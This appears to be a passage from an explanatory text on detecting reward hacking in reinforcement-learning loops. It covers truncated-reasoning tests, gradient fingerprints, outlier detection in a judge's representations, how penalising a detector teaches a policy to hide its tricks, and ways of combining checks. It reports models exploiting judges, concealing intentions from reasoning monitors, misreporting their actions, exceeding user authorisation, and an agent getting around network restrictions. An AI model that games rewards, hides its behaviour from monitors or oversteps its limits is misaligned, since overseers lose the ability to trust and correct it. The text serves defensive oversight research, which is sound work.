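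Larger monitors generally did better, though a 72-billion-parameter monitor was only slightly better than one with 14 billion. More capable policies were harder to catch because their reasoning was more convincing. OpenAI reported in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning had become harder to monitor.

An admission in the reasoning is strong evidence of a trick if someone confirms the trick in the answer, but the absence of an admission is much weaker evidence that there is no trick.

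### Cutting the reasoning short

The same study proposes a test, TRACE, that does not rely on what the reasoning says. It starts from the idea that exploiting a loophole is usually easier than solving the problem, so a policy that cheats can earn its reward before it has done much reasoning. The test works as follows:

1. Cut the reasoning at several points, from near the beginning to the end.
2. At each point, force the policy to answer at once, and score the answers. For mathematics, the researchers sampled five.
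3. Plot the average reward against the share of the reasoning kept, and take the area under the curve.
4. Flag the response if this area exceeds the starting policy's average.

Suppose the cuts keep 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of the reasoning. A policy that solves the problem might earn average rewards of 0, 0, 0.2, 0.4 and 1, which gives an area of 0.275. A policy that copies a leaked answer might earn 0.8 at the first cut and 1 at the rest, for an area of 0.975.

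To obtain true labels, the researchers either replaced the leaked answer with a wrong one and checked whether the policy still solved the problem, or repaired the faulty checker and rescored the response. TRACE improved on the 72-billion-parameter monitor by over 65% in mathematics and on a 32-billion-parameter monitor by over 30% in coding. For a three-billion-parameter policy with leaked answers, TRACE's F1 was close to 1.0 in mathematics, against about 0.7 for the monitor. In coding, TRACE's F1 was about 0.6. Reasoning length and KL divergence changed similarly whether or not the policy cheated, so neither would have revealed the cheating.

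TRACE can also help developers find an unknown loophole. The researchers trained a policy on data in which about a quarter of the problems leaked the answer, disguised as a problem number. They then split the policy's responses into two groups by TRACE score and asked a language model to compare the groups, and it identified the problem number as the loophole. The comparison failed when they grouped the responses by the reasoning monitor's verdicts instead.

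The test assumes that an honest answer takes work. On a multiple-choice question, the policy can guess and earn an early reward without any exploit. A good loop could also produce high scores if the policy learned to solve problems almost immediately but kept writing long explanations. The researchers suggest measuring that effect on questions known to have no loopholes. If the starting policy already cheats, the threshold is too high. One small policy stopped reasoning, so the test had no reasoning to cut.

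The researchers planted every loophole in these experiments, and the tasks had short answers or programs to check. Open-ended writing scored by a judge is a harder case. A model needs little reasoning to add a flattering closing line, but it also needs little to answer a simple request honestly, so TRACE might give both a high score.

### Fingerprints from gradients

In *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints*, Wang, Pham and colleagues (2026) examine the policy's internals instead of cutting its text. For each response, they calculate a *gradient*, which describes how small changes to the model's parameters would change the probability of that response, and therefore the direction in which training on it would push the model. Two responses that use the same trick may have similar gradients even if their reasoning reads differently.

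A full gradient has as many entries as the model has parameters. The method therefore selects the five layers that change the model's internal representation most, adds a small set of adjustable parameters to each, and calculates the gradient only for those parameters. A fixed random projection compresses the result, and rescaling gives every *fingerprint* the same length. A clustering algorithm divides the fingerprints into two groups. Someone reads the 16 responses nearest the centre of each group and decides which group is cheating. In the experiments, strong language models did this reading instead of human experts.

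The score for a response depends on its squared distances to the two centres, d_h for the hacking group and d_c for the clean one:

S = exp(−d_h) / (exp(−d_h) + exp(−d_c))

For example, with d_h = 0.4 and d_c = 1.2, S is 0.69, so the response probably belongs with the hacked ones.

On multiple-choice logic problems, where the policy could get the right answer with faulty reasoning, F1 was about 80%, compared with 60% for TRACE and 40% for a reasoning monitor. On programming problems with leaked solutions, it was about 80%, compared with 60% for TRACE and 10% for the monitor. GPT-5 supplied the true labels for the logic problems, so those results depend on its judgement of the reasoning.

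The method has a serious weakness when used on a settled loop. Its F1 fell once more than 90% of the mathematics responses were hacked, because the algorithm tends to form groups of similar size. The researchers consider detection less relevant at that stage, but a developer checking a converged policy may face that case. The invented loop at β = 0.05, for example, fabricates 90% of its answers. The algorithm will also divide a good loop's answers into two groups, perhaps by topic, and the reader has to recognise that neither group consists of hacked answers. Adding answers from the starting policy could make the groups more balanced, though the researchers did not test this.

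### Outliers in the judge's representation

An answer that exploits a judge may also look unusual in the judge's internal representations. In *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025) train a judge to compress each answer into a short list of numbers, rewarding it for keeping information that predicts human preferences and penalising it for keeping anything else.

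They then record the mean μ and covariance Σ of these numbers over the starting policy's answers. A new answer with representation s is at a distance of

D = √((s − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (s − μ))

The *Mahalanobis distance*, D, measures how far an answer lies from the mean relative to the usual spread in each direction. If the starting answers have a standard deviation of 1 in one direction and 0.1 in another, a shift of 0.5 from the mean gives D = 0.5 in the first and D = 5 in the second.

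If the starting answers follow a normal distribution, D² follows a known distribution, so developers can calculate how rare each distance should be. The test flags answers more extreme than, say, 99% of starting answers would be. About 1% of the starting policy's answers should be flagged, and a share well above 1% after training is the warning sign.

Miao and colleagues tested four models with seven or eight billion parameters on fifteen datasets. Hacked answers were consistently outliers, while the trained policies' normal answers stayed close to the answers from before training. GPT-4 labelled the hacked answers by checking for common patterns of hacking, so any hacked answer it missed would have counted as normal.

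The effect did not appear in standard reward models, so developers cannot simply apply the test to a judge they already have. Like other measures of drift, the test can miss faults that the starting policy had and wrongly flag improvements.

### What each test assumes

| Test | Needs suspected features in advance? | Access and reference data | Likely to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewriting and rescoring | Yes | Judge and gold scores; starting answers | Faults in meaning |
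| Stress test | Yes | Judge scores; labelled examples to set the threshold | Tricks that survive a change of layout |
| Reading the reasoning | No, though instructions help | Written reasoning | Tricks that the reasoning does not mention |
| TRACE | No | Control over the policy's reasoning; a clean starting policy | Tricks that take as much work as the task |
| Gradient fingerprints | No | Policy weights; a few responses to read from each group | Tricks in nearly every answer |
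| Latent outliers | No | A specially trained judge; clean starting answers | Faults already common at the start |

A developer who can only use a model through a paid service may be limited to rewriting and stress tests, because such services often withhold the model's weights and full reasoning.

The stress test also assumes a frozen judge. If the judge changes between rounds, a different reaction to formatting may come from the judge rather than the policy. Akter and colleagues suggest scoring the rewrites with a saved copy of the judge, but have not tested this in a loop that retrains the judge.

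### Training against a test

Suppose we add a good test to the reward in the invented case, so that the policy loses 0.5 points whenever the test flags an answer. The test can detect four-fifths of the starting policy's inventions but not the rest. At β = 0.1, the formula for the settled policy gives these results.

| | Without the penalty | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Answers that are inventions | 49% | 16% |
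| Answers that the test flags | 39% | 0.4% |
| Share of inventions that the test catches | 80% | 3% |
| Average true value | 0.41 | 0.61 |

The penalty makes the policy much better, but it also ruins the test as evidence, for the same reason that training on a panel of judges weakens disagreement as a warning sign. A developer who saw only 0.4% of answers flagged would think inventions had almost disappeared.

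This calculation only reweights answers that the policy could already give, but a policy can also learn new ways to hide a trick. The TRACE paper cites work by Baker and colleagues in which a model learned to conceal its intentions after developers rewarded it for satisfying a monitor of its reasoning. Wang and colleagues expect that penalising high TRACE scores would similarly produce tricks that earn the reward only after the full reasoning, but they did not test this. The stress-test paper reports attacks that exploited knowledge of its detector and reduced precision to 65.9%.

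Filtering training data with a test also creates pressure, although one round may be mild. In the fingerprint study, Wang and colleagues stopped training before cheating took over, sampled new responses, and fine-tuned the policy only on correct ones that passed a filter. The table shows the share of problems the policy still solved when the leaked answer was wrong.

| Training | Mathematics | Code |
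|---|---|---|
| No leaked answers | 48.4% | 36.5% |
| Leaked answers, no intervention | 5.7% | 16.2% |
| Checkpoint before filtering | 30.5% | 19.6% |
| Filtered at random | 32.0% | 15.9% |
| Filtered with TRACE | 35.0% | 15.4% |
| Filtered with fingerprints | 37.1% | 23.3% |

The fingerprint filter helped in both tasks, although the policies remained well below those trained without leaked answers. The result is convincing because the researchers measured it by swapping the leaked answers rather than by checking the new responses for clean fingerprints.

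The latent-outlier study also used its distance, D, in training, by subtracting a multiple of it from the reward. GPT-4 preferred the resulting answers somewhat more often than answers from training with the same judge and no penalty. But a low share of outliers would then be weak evidence of good behaviour, because the policy had been trained to stay close to the starting answers.

Developers who use a test in training therefore need a different one for the final check. For stress tests, they can at least prepare new rewrites. When Akter and colleagues switched to three kinds of rewrite they had not used to set the threshold, including reordered sentences and a change of register, F1 fell only from 0.734 to 0.709. New rewrites should help if the policy has learned to pass the old ones, but not if it exploits something unrelated to form.

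## Combining the checks into a verdict

The checks a developer has kept out of training will rarely all agree. If they err independently, the developer can combine their results by multiplying the likelihood ratios. The rates in this section's worked cases are illustrative.

Suppose the estimate of misalignment starts at 30%, which is odds of 0.43. The gold reward has not clearly fallen, the judges kept for monitoring disagree more than they did, and a probe about nonexistent things shows no rise in inventions. With the rates from earlier sections, the estimate moves like this:

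| Result | Rate in misaligned loops | Rate in good loops | Likelihood ratio | Estimate afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No clear fall in gold reward | 60% | 95% | 0.63 | 21% |
| Judges disagree more | 60% | 35% | 1.71 | 32% |
| No rise in inventions | 50% | 95% | 0.53 | 20% |

If inventions had risen, the last ratio would have been 10 and the final estimate 82%, because one result that good loops rarely produce can outweigh several weak ones.

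### When two checks share a blind spot

Suppose two checks each flag 60% of misaligned loops and 10% of good ones. Passing one check then has a likelihood ratio of 0.40/0.90 = 0.44, and passing both would lower the estimated probability of misalignment from 30% to 8% if the checks were independent.

Now suppose a third of misaligned loops have a fault that neither check can detect, such as confidently invented claims that the gold reward and the panel both overrate. Each check flags only 10% of those loops, the same rate as for good loops, and 85% of the other misaligned loops, so it still flags 60% of misaligned loops overall. Both checks pass 28.5% of misaligned loops, compared with 16% if the checks were independent. The table extends this case to more checks that can't detect the fault.

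| Checks passed | Estimate if independent | Estimate with the shared blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 16% |
| 2 | 7.8% | 13.1% |
| 3 | 3.6% | 12.6% |
| 5 | 0.7% | 12.5% |

Further passes cannot push the estimate below 12.5%, because they say nothing about the third of misaligned loops that all the checks miss. The correct way to combine two results is

combined ratio = ratio for A × P(B | A, misaligned) / P(B | A, good)

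where A and B are the two results. In this case, 71% of the misaligned loops that pass one check also pass the other, compared with 90% of good loops, so the extra pass has a ratio of 0.79 instead of 0.44.

Two alarms are weaker evidence of misalignment if the same harmless behaviour can trigger both, but a shared blind spot doesn't weaken them. Suppose 8% of good loops lengthen their answers harmlessly and trip both checks. The likelihood ratio for two alarms is then at most 0.60/0.08 = 7.5, compared with 36 if the checks were independent, and the estimated probability of misalignment rises to at most 76% instead of 94%.

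Wang and colleagues planted biases in a training judge and found what looks like a blind spot it shared with the language model that judges Arena-Hard. A policy that had learned to praise itself scored 23.7 on an instruction-following benchmark, down from 31.7 before training. On Arena-Hard it scored 10.5, slightly above the starting model's 10.3 and the cleanly trained policy's 8.5. The researchers suspect that Arena-Hard's judge favours the same habits. A developer who counted the training reward and Arena-Hard as two independent passes would have badly misjudged the policy.

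Measuring how often checks fail together requires many loops whose true state is known. The detection agent in that study caught all six hacked runs, but a detector that catches only 61% of hacked runs would catch all six 5% of the time. Even if the agent had raised no alarm on the two runs without hacking, its false-alarm rate could have been as high as 78% by the same 5% standard. A developer who doesn't know how often the checks fail together can group those that share data, a model family or a method, and count one check from each group. They should choose that check before seeing the results.

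### What different patterns suggest

| Pattern | Likeliest reading | What else could explain it | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wide gap, gold reward below its starting level | The policy exploits the judge's errors | The gold reward undervalues a better kind of answer | Experts compare old and new answers without knowing which is which |
| Wide gap, gold reward above its starting level | Real gains mixed with exploitation | Noise in the judge or the gold reward | Check whether the capture index climbs during training |
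| Narrow gap, but readers object | The gold reward shares the judge's error or leaves something out | Readers dislike a harmless change of style | Turn the objection into a probe and count |
| Judges agree, but behaviour has moved far | Useful learning, or a trick that fools the whole panel | The drift comes from a change in prompts or sampling | Label high-scoring answers on which the judges agree |
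| All quiet | A good loop, if the checks cover the likely faults | The fault lies outside the test prompts, or the policy stalled early | Write new probes, then try a limited release |

The gold reward covers more answers than readers do, but a larger sample only reduces random error. Its wider coverage is therefore no reason to trust it over readers who object despite a narrow gap. If readers show that an answer is false, a thousand favourable scores from a measure that cannot check facts are not evidence against that finding.

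The all-quiet pattern can last until people use the model for real work. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes limited internal use of a model trained for long tasks. Staff saw new kinds of failure that the existing tests had missed because they covered the wrong situations. OpenAI paused access, built tests from those failures, improved the training and added monitoring of whole sessions before restoring limited access.

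### Repeated looks

A test with a 5% false-alarm rate will wrongly flag one good policy in twenty if the developer runs it once. If they run it at 20 checkpoints, the chance of at least one false alarm is

1 − 0.95²⁰ = 0.64

This assumes that false alarms at different checkpoints are independent. Neighbouring checkpoints behave alike and often answer the same prompts, so the real figure is usually lower, though still above 5%.

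The simplest correction divides the 5% by the number of looks, which leaves 0.25% for each of the 20. The overall chance of a false alarm then cannot exceed 5%, however the results depend on one another. However, the corrected test is less sensitive. With 500 prompts and a standard deviation of 1, a single uncorrected test would raise an alarm if the gold reward fell by 0.07, while the corrected test would need a fall of 0.13.

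Another approach is to require two signals at once, as Wang and colleagues did when they dated the onset of hacking by both the reward gap and the prevalence of the trick. If each signal gives a false alarm at 5% of looks, independently of the other, both will do so at 0.25% of looks, or in about 5% of good runs over 20 looks. The gain disappears if the same harmless change sets off both signals.

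Each of these rules works only if the developer sets it before seeing the curves. Otherwise they can move the threshold until a promising run passes, or keep testing new features until one looks alarming. A development team could follow the rent-seeking study, in which Wang and colleagues froze their hypotheses, metrics and decision rules before each experiment and logged every later change along with what they knew when they made it.

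A fixed threshold should also come with an action. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) describes a rule that when an alert concerns a critical security boundary, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Slow drift in a reward loop rarely needs an answer that quickly, but a rule of this form still prevents a team from continuing to train while it argues about a warning.

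### Sequential tests

A *sequential test* lets developers check the results as often as they like without exceeding a chosen false-alarm rate. One version uses a running likelihood ratio. Suppose a developer tolerates invention in up to 2% of answers to a probe and wants to detect a rate of 6%. Each answer containing an invention multiplies the ratio by 0.06/0.02 = 3, and each sound answer multiplies it by 0.94/0.98 ≈ 0.96. The developer raises an alarm if the ratio ever reaches 20.

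| Checkpoint | Inventions in 50 new answers | Ratio for this checkpoint | Running ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.39 | 0.39 |
| 2 | 3 | 3.8 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 4 | 11.9 | 17.7 |
| 4 | 2 | 1.2 | 21.5 |

The alarm goes off at the fourth checkpoint, after 10 inventions in 200 answers.

The limit of 20 comes from an argument about fair bets. If the true rate is 2%, the expected multiplier for each answer is 0.02 × 3 + 0.98 × 0.96 ≈ 1, so the running ratio behaves like the wealth of a gambler who starts with one coin and makes only fair bets. If the gambler stops on reaching 20 coins, their expected wealth cannot exceed the one coin they started with, so their chance of reaching 20 is at most 1 in 20. The false-alarm rate is therefore at most 5%, however many times the ratio is checked. This result, known as Ville's inequality, also holds if the true rate is below 2%.

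The guarantee depends on testing each checkpoint with new prompts. If the developer reuses the same 50, a prompt that happens to provoke an invention will count again at every checkpoint. Testing 20 checkpoints with 50 prompts each therefore requires 1,000 different prompts.

A long good record can also delay detection of a late change. After ten checkpoints with one invention each, the running ratio is about 0.00008, so if a fault appears at the eleventh, the ratio will take several more checkpoints to reach the limit of 20. The developer can instead start a new test at checkpoints 1, 6, 11 and 16, each with a limit of 80. Each test then has a false-alarm rate of at most 1.25%, so the total is at most 5%.

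For a policy that has already settled, the developer can add a lower limit and stop reading once the evidence is good enough. If they clear the policy when the ratio falls below 0.1, they have at most a 10% chance of clearing one that invents 6% of its answers. Abraham Wald developed tests with two limits like these in the 1940s.

### Disturbing the loop

Developers can also change a copy of the loop, keep training it and see where it settles. They need to measure the quality of the behaviour it settles on, because a return to the original behaviour shows only that this behaviour is stable. In the majority-vote example, after a small change to the policy, training restores an all-wrong policy as quickly as an all-correct one.

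**Loosening the KL penalty** lets training optimise harder against the judge. In the invented case, halving the penalty from β = 0.1 cuts true value by more than half, whereas with an accurate judge true value would rise slightly. If the gold reward falls as the penalty loosens, that is good evidence of an error that training can exploit, but it does not show that the current policy is already worse than the starting model. The invented loop at β = 0.3 would also fail this test, even though it improves slightly on the starting model. If the gold reward does not fall, the current policy is probably not close to a collapse that this measure could detect.

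The developer can **swap the judge** for another of similar accuracy, but should retrain from the same starting model, since a settled policy may no longer produce the answers that the new judge prefers. If the two judges lead to very different behaviour, the peculiarities of at least one are shaping the policy. In the rent-seeking study, the Qwen policy that learned to deflect wrote answers averaging 847 tokens, twice as long as those from the Qwen policy that learned to invent. If both judges lead to the same behaviour, they may both be right or share an error.

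With a frozen judge and a fixed reference model, the penalised objective has only one optimum, so if rerunning the loop with a different seed produces different behaviour, at least one run has stopped short of that optimum. The run that scores higher on the objective gives a lower bound on what the loop could have reached. If the runs agree, luck is a less likely explanation, but their agreement doesn't test the judge.

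If **restarting from an earlier checkpoint** gives a different result, the outcome depends on the path training took, perhaps because the policy happened to find a trick on one run. If the result is the same, rolling back and retraining will not remove the fault.

The most informative restart begins from behaviour the developer knows is good. Suppose they fine-tune a copy of the policy until it answers correctly 90% of the time, then resume training at β = 0.1 with the penalty still tied to the original starting model. Under the flawed judge, invented answers rise back to 49% and true value falls to 0.41. Under an accurate judge, the policy settles at 96% correct. If resumed training replaces good answers with bad ones, the loop must be rewarding the bad ones. If the policy keeps its good answers, the judge may be sound and the original run may have failed because it explored too little.

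### The cost of each mistake

A developer who holds back a good policy loses time, computing power and whatever the policy would have done for users. One who accepts a misaligned policy harms users and may also spoil later training, if the policy's answers or its users' ratings feed the next round. With p for the estimated probability of misalignment, holding back has the lower expected cost when

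p > cost of a false alarm / (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss)

If a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm, the developer should hold the policy back when the probability that it is misaligned exceeds 1/11, or about 9%. In the blind-spot example, a developer who assumed the checks were independent would estimate 7.8% after two passes and release the policy. The correct estimate is 13.1%, which is above 9%, so the developer should hold it back.

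The developer can also run another test. At 13.1%, holding the policy back has an expected loss of 0.87 false alarms. A further check with the same error rates but no shared blind spot would reduce that to 0.61, so it is worth up to about a quarter of a false alarm. A third check with the old blind spot would be worth nothing for this decision, because the estimate would stay above 9% whether the policy passed or not, and the developer would hold it back either way.

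The threshold should depend on what the policy will be able to do. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says the company requires a safety review before a model moves from sandboxed research to internal use, and again before it goes to outside users. If a miss is twice as bad as a false alarm in the sandbox and a hundred times as bad after a wide release, the thresholds are 33% and 1%. With a 13% estimate, experiments could continue in the sandbox, but the policy could not be released. Getting from 30% to below 1% would take five independent passes of the kind in the table, and no number of passes would be enough if the checks shared the blind spot.

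OpenAI's recent responses to security incidents give some idea of how much computing and time caution can take, although they weren't prompted by a suspect reward loop. Help Net Security reports that OpenAI's expanded monitoring added an estimated 20% to the inference computing it covered. After an agent in training got around network restrictions on 20 September 2026, OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*.

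### Rolling back, repairing the judge or continuing

Rolling back makes sense if an earlier checkpoint is clearly better on a measure that was not used to select it. This can produce an acceptable policy quickly, but resuming training with the same judge and settings will probably reproduce the fault.

If the fault comes from something the judge overrates, the developer has to repair the judge before training further. They should then usually restart from the original model, which was more reliable in experiments by Wolf and colleagues. The repaired judge also needs to be checked again, since it may have new errors.

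Continuing training is reasonable if a warning turns out to be false, or if the reward went flat because the loop had lost its learning signal. Training can continue at a smaller scale. In August 2026, OpenAI kept its largest planned reinforcement-learning run on hold while it used smaller runs to test its safeguards and gather evidence of alignment.

By contrast, the company held back GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October 2026. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that in some internal tests the model did not accurately disclose what it had done, and that it tended to go beyond what users had authorised. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* notes that it had also become less inclined to give up on difficult tasks. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described the decision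 as a trade-off. An average over all the tests might have hidden the problem, because greater persistence could have offset worse honesty.

OpenAI compared the model with its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, and found that it had regressed. Thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* quotes a Wall Street Journal report that the company hopes to use the same base model for further reinforcement learning. In the terms used here, it would return to the starting model and run the loop again. Jain's account gives test results but no diagnosis of the reward, so outsiders cannot tell whether a new run would avoid the same faults.

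If any single test can block a release, false alarms will block some good models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) lists separate tests of whether the model obeys restrictions, deceives users, misbehaves in realistic work and behaves differently when it suspects a test, along with evaluations by two outside organisations. If a company ran 20 independent tests with a 5% false-alarm rate and let each one block a release, it would block 64% of good models. It would therefore need stronger evidence before counting a test as failed, or it would need to repeat each failed test with new prompts.

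A *safety case* can bring such evidence together. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines it as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. OpenAI published guidelines on 29 September 2026 for working towards safety cases for reinforcement learning. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* lists recommendations to remove exploitable tasks from the training data, penalise attempts to cheat, keep records that nobody can alter, and set thresholds that block progress if models too often recognise that they are being tested. The guidelines also advise hiding a model's reasoning from automated graders, which would help keep that reasoning useful as a check.

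OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and accepts that it will be hard to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power. A safety case for a reward loop would have to explain why the checks are unlikely to all miss the same fault, which even a long list of passed tests does not do.
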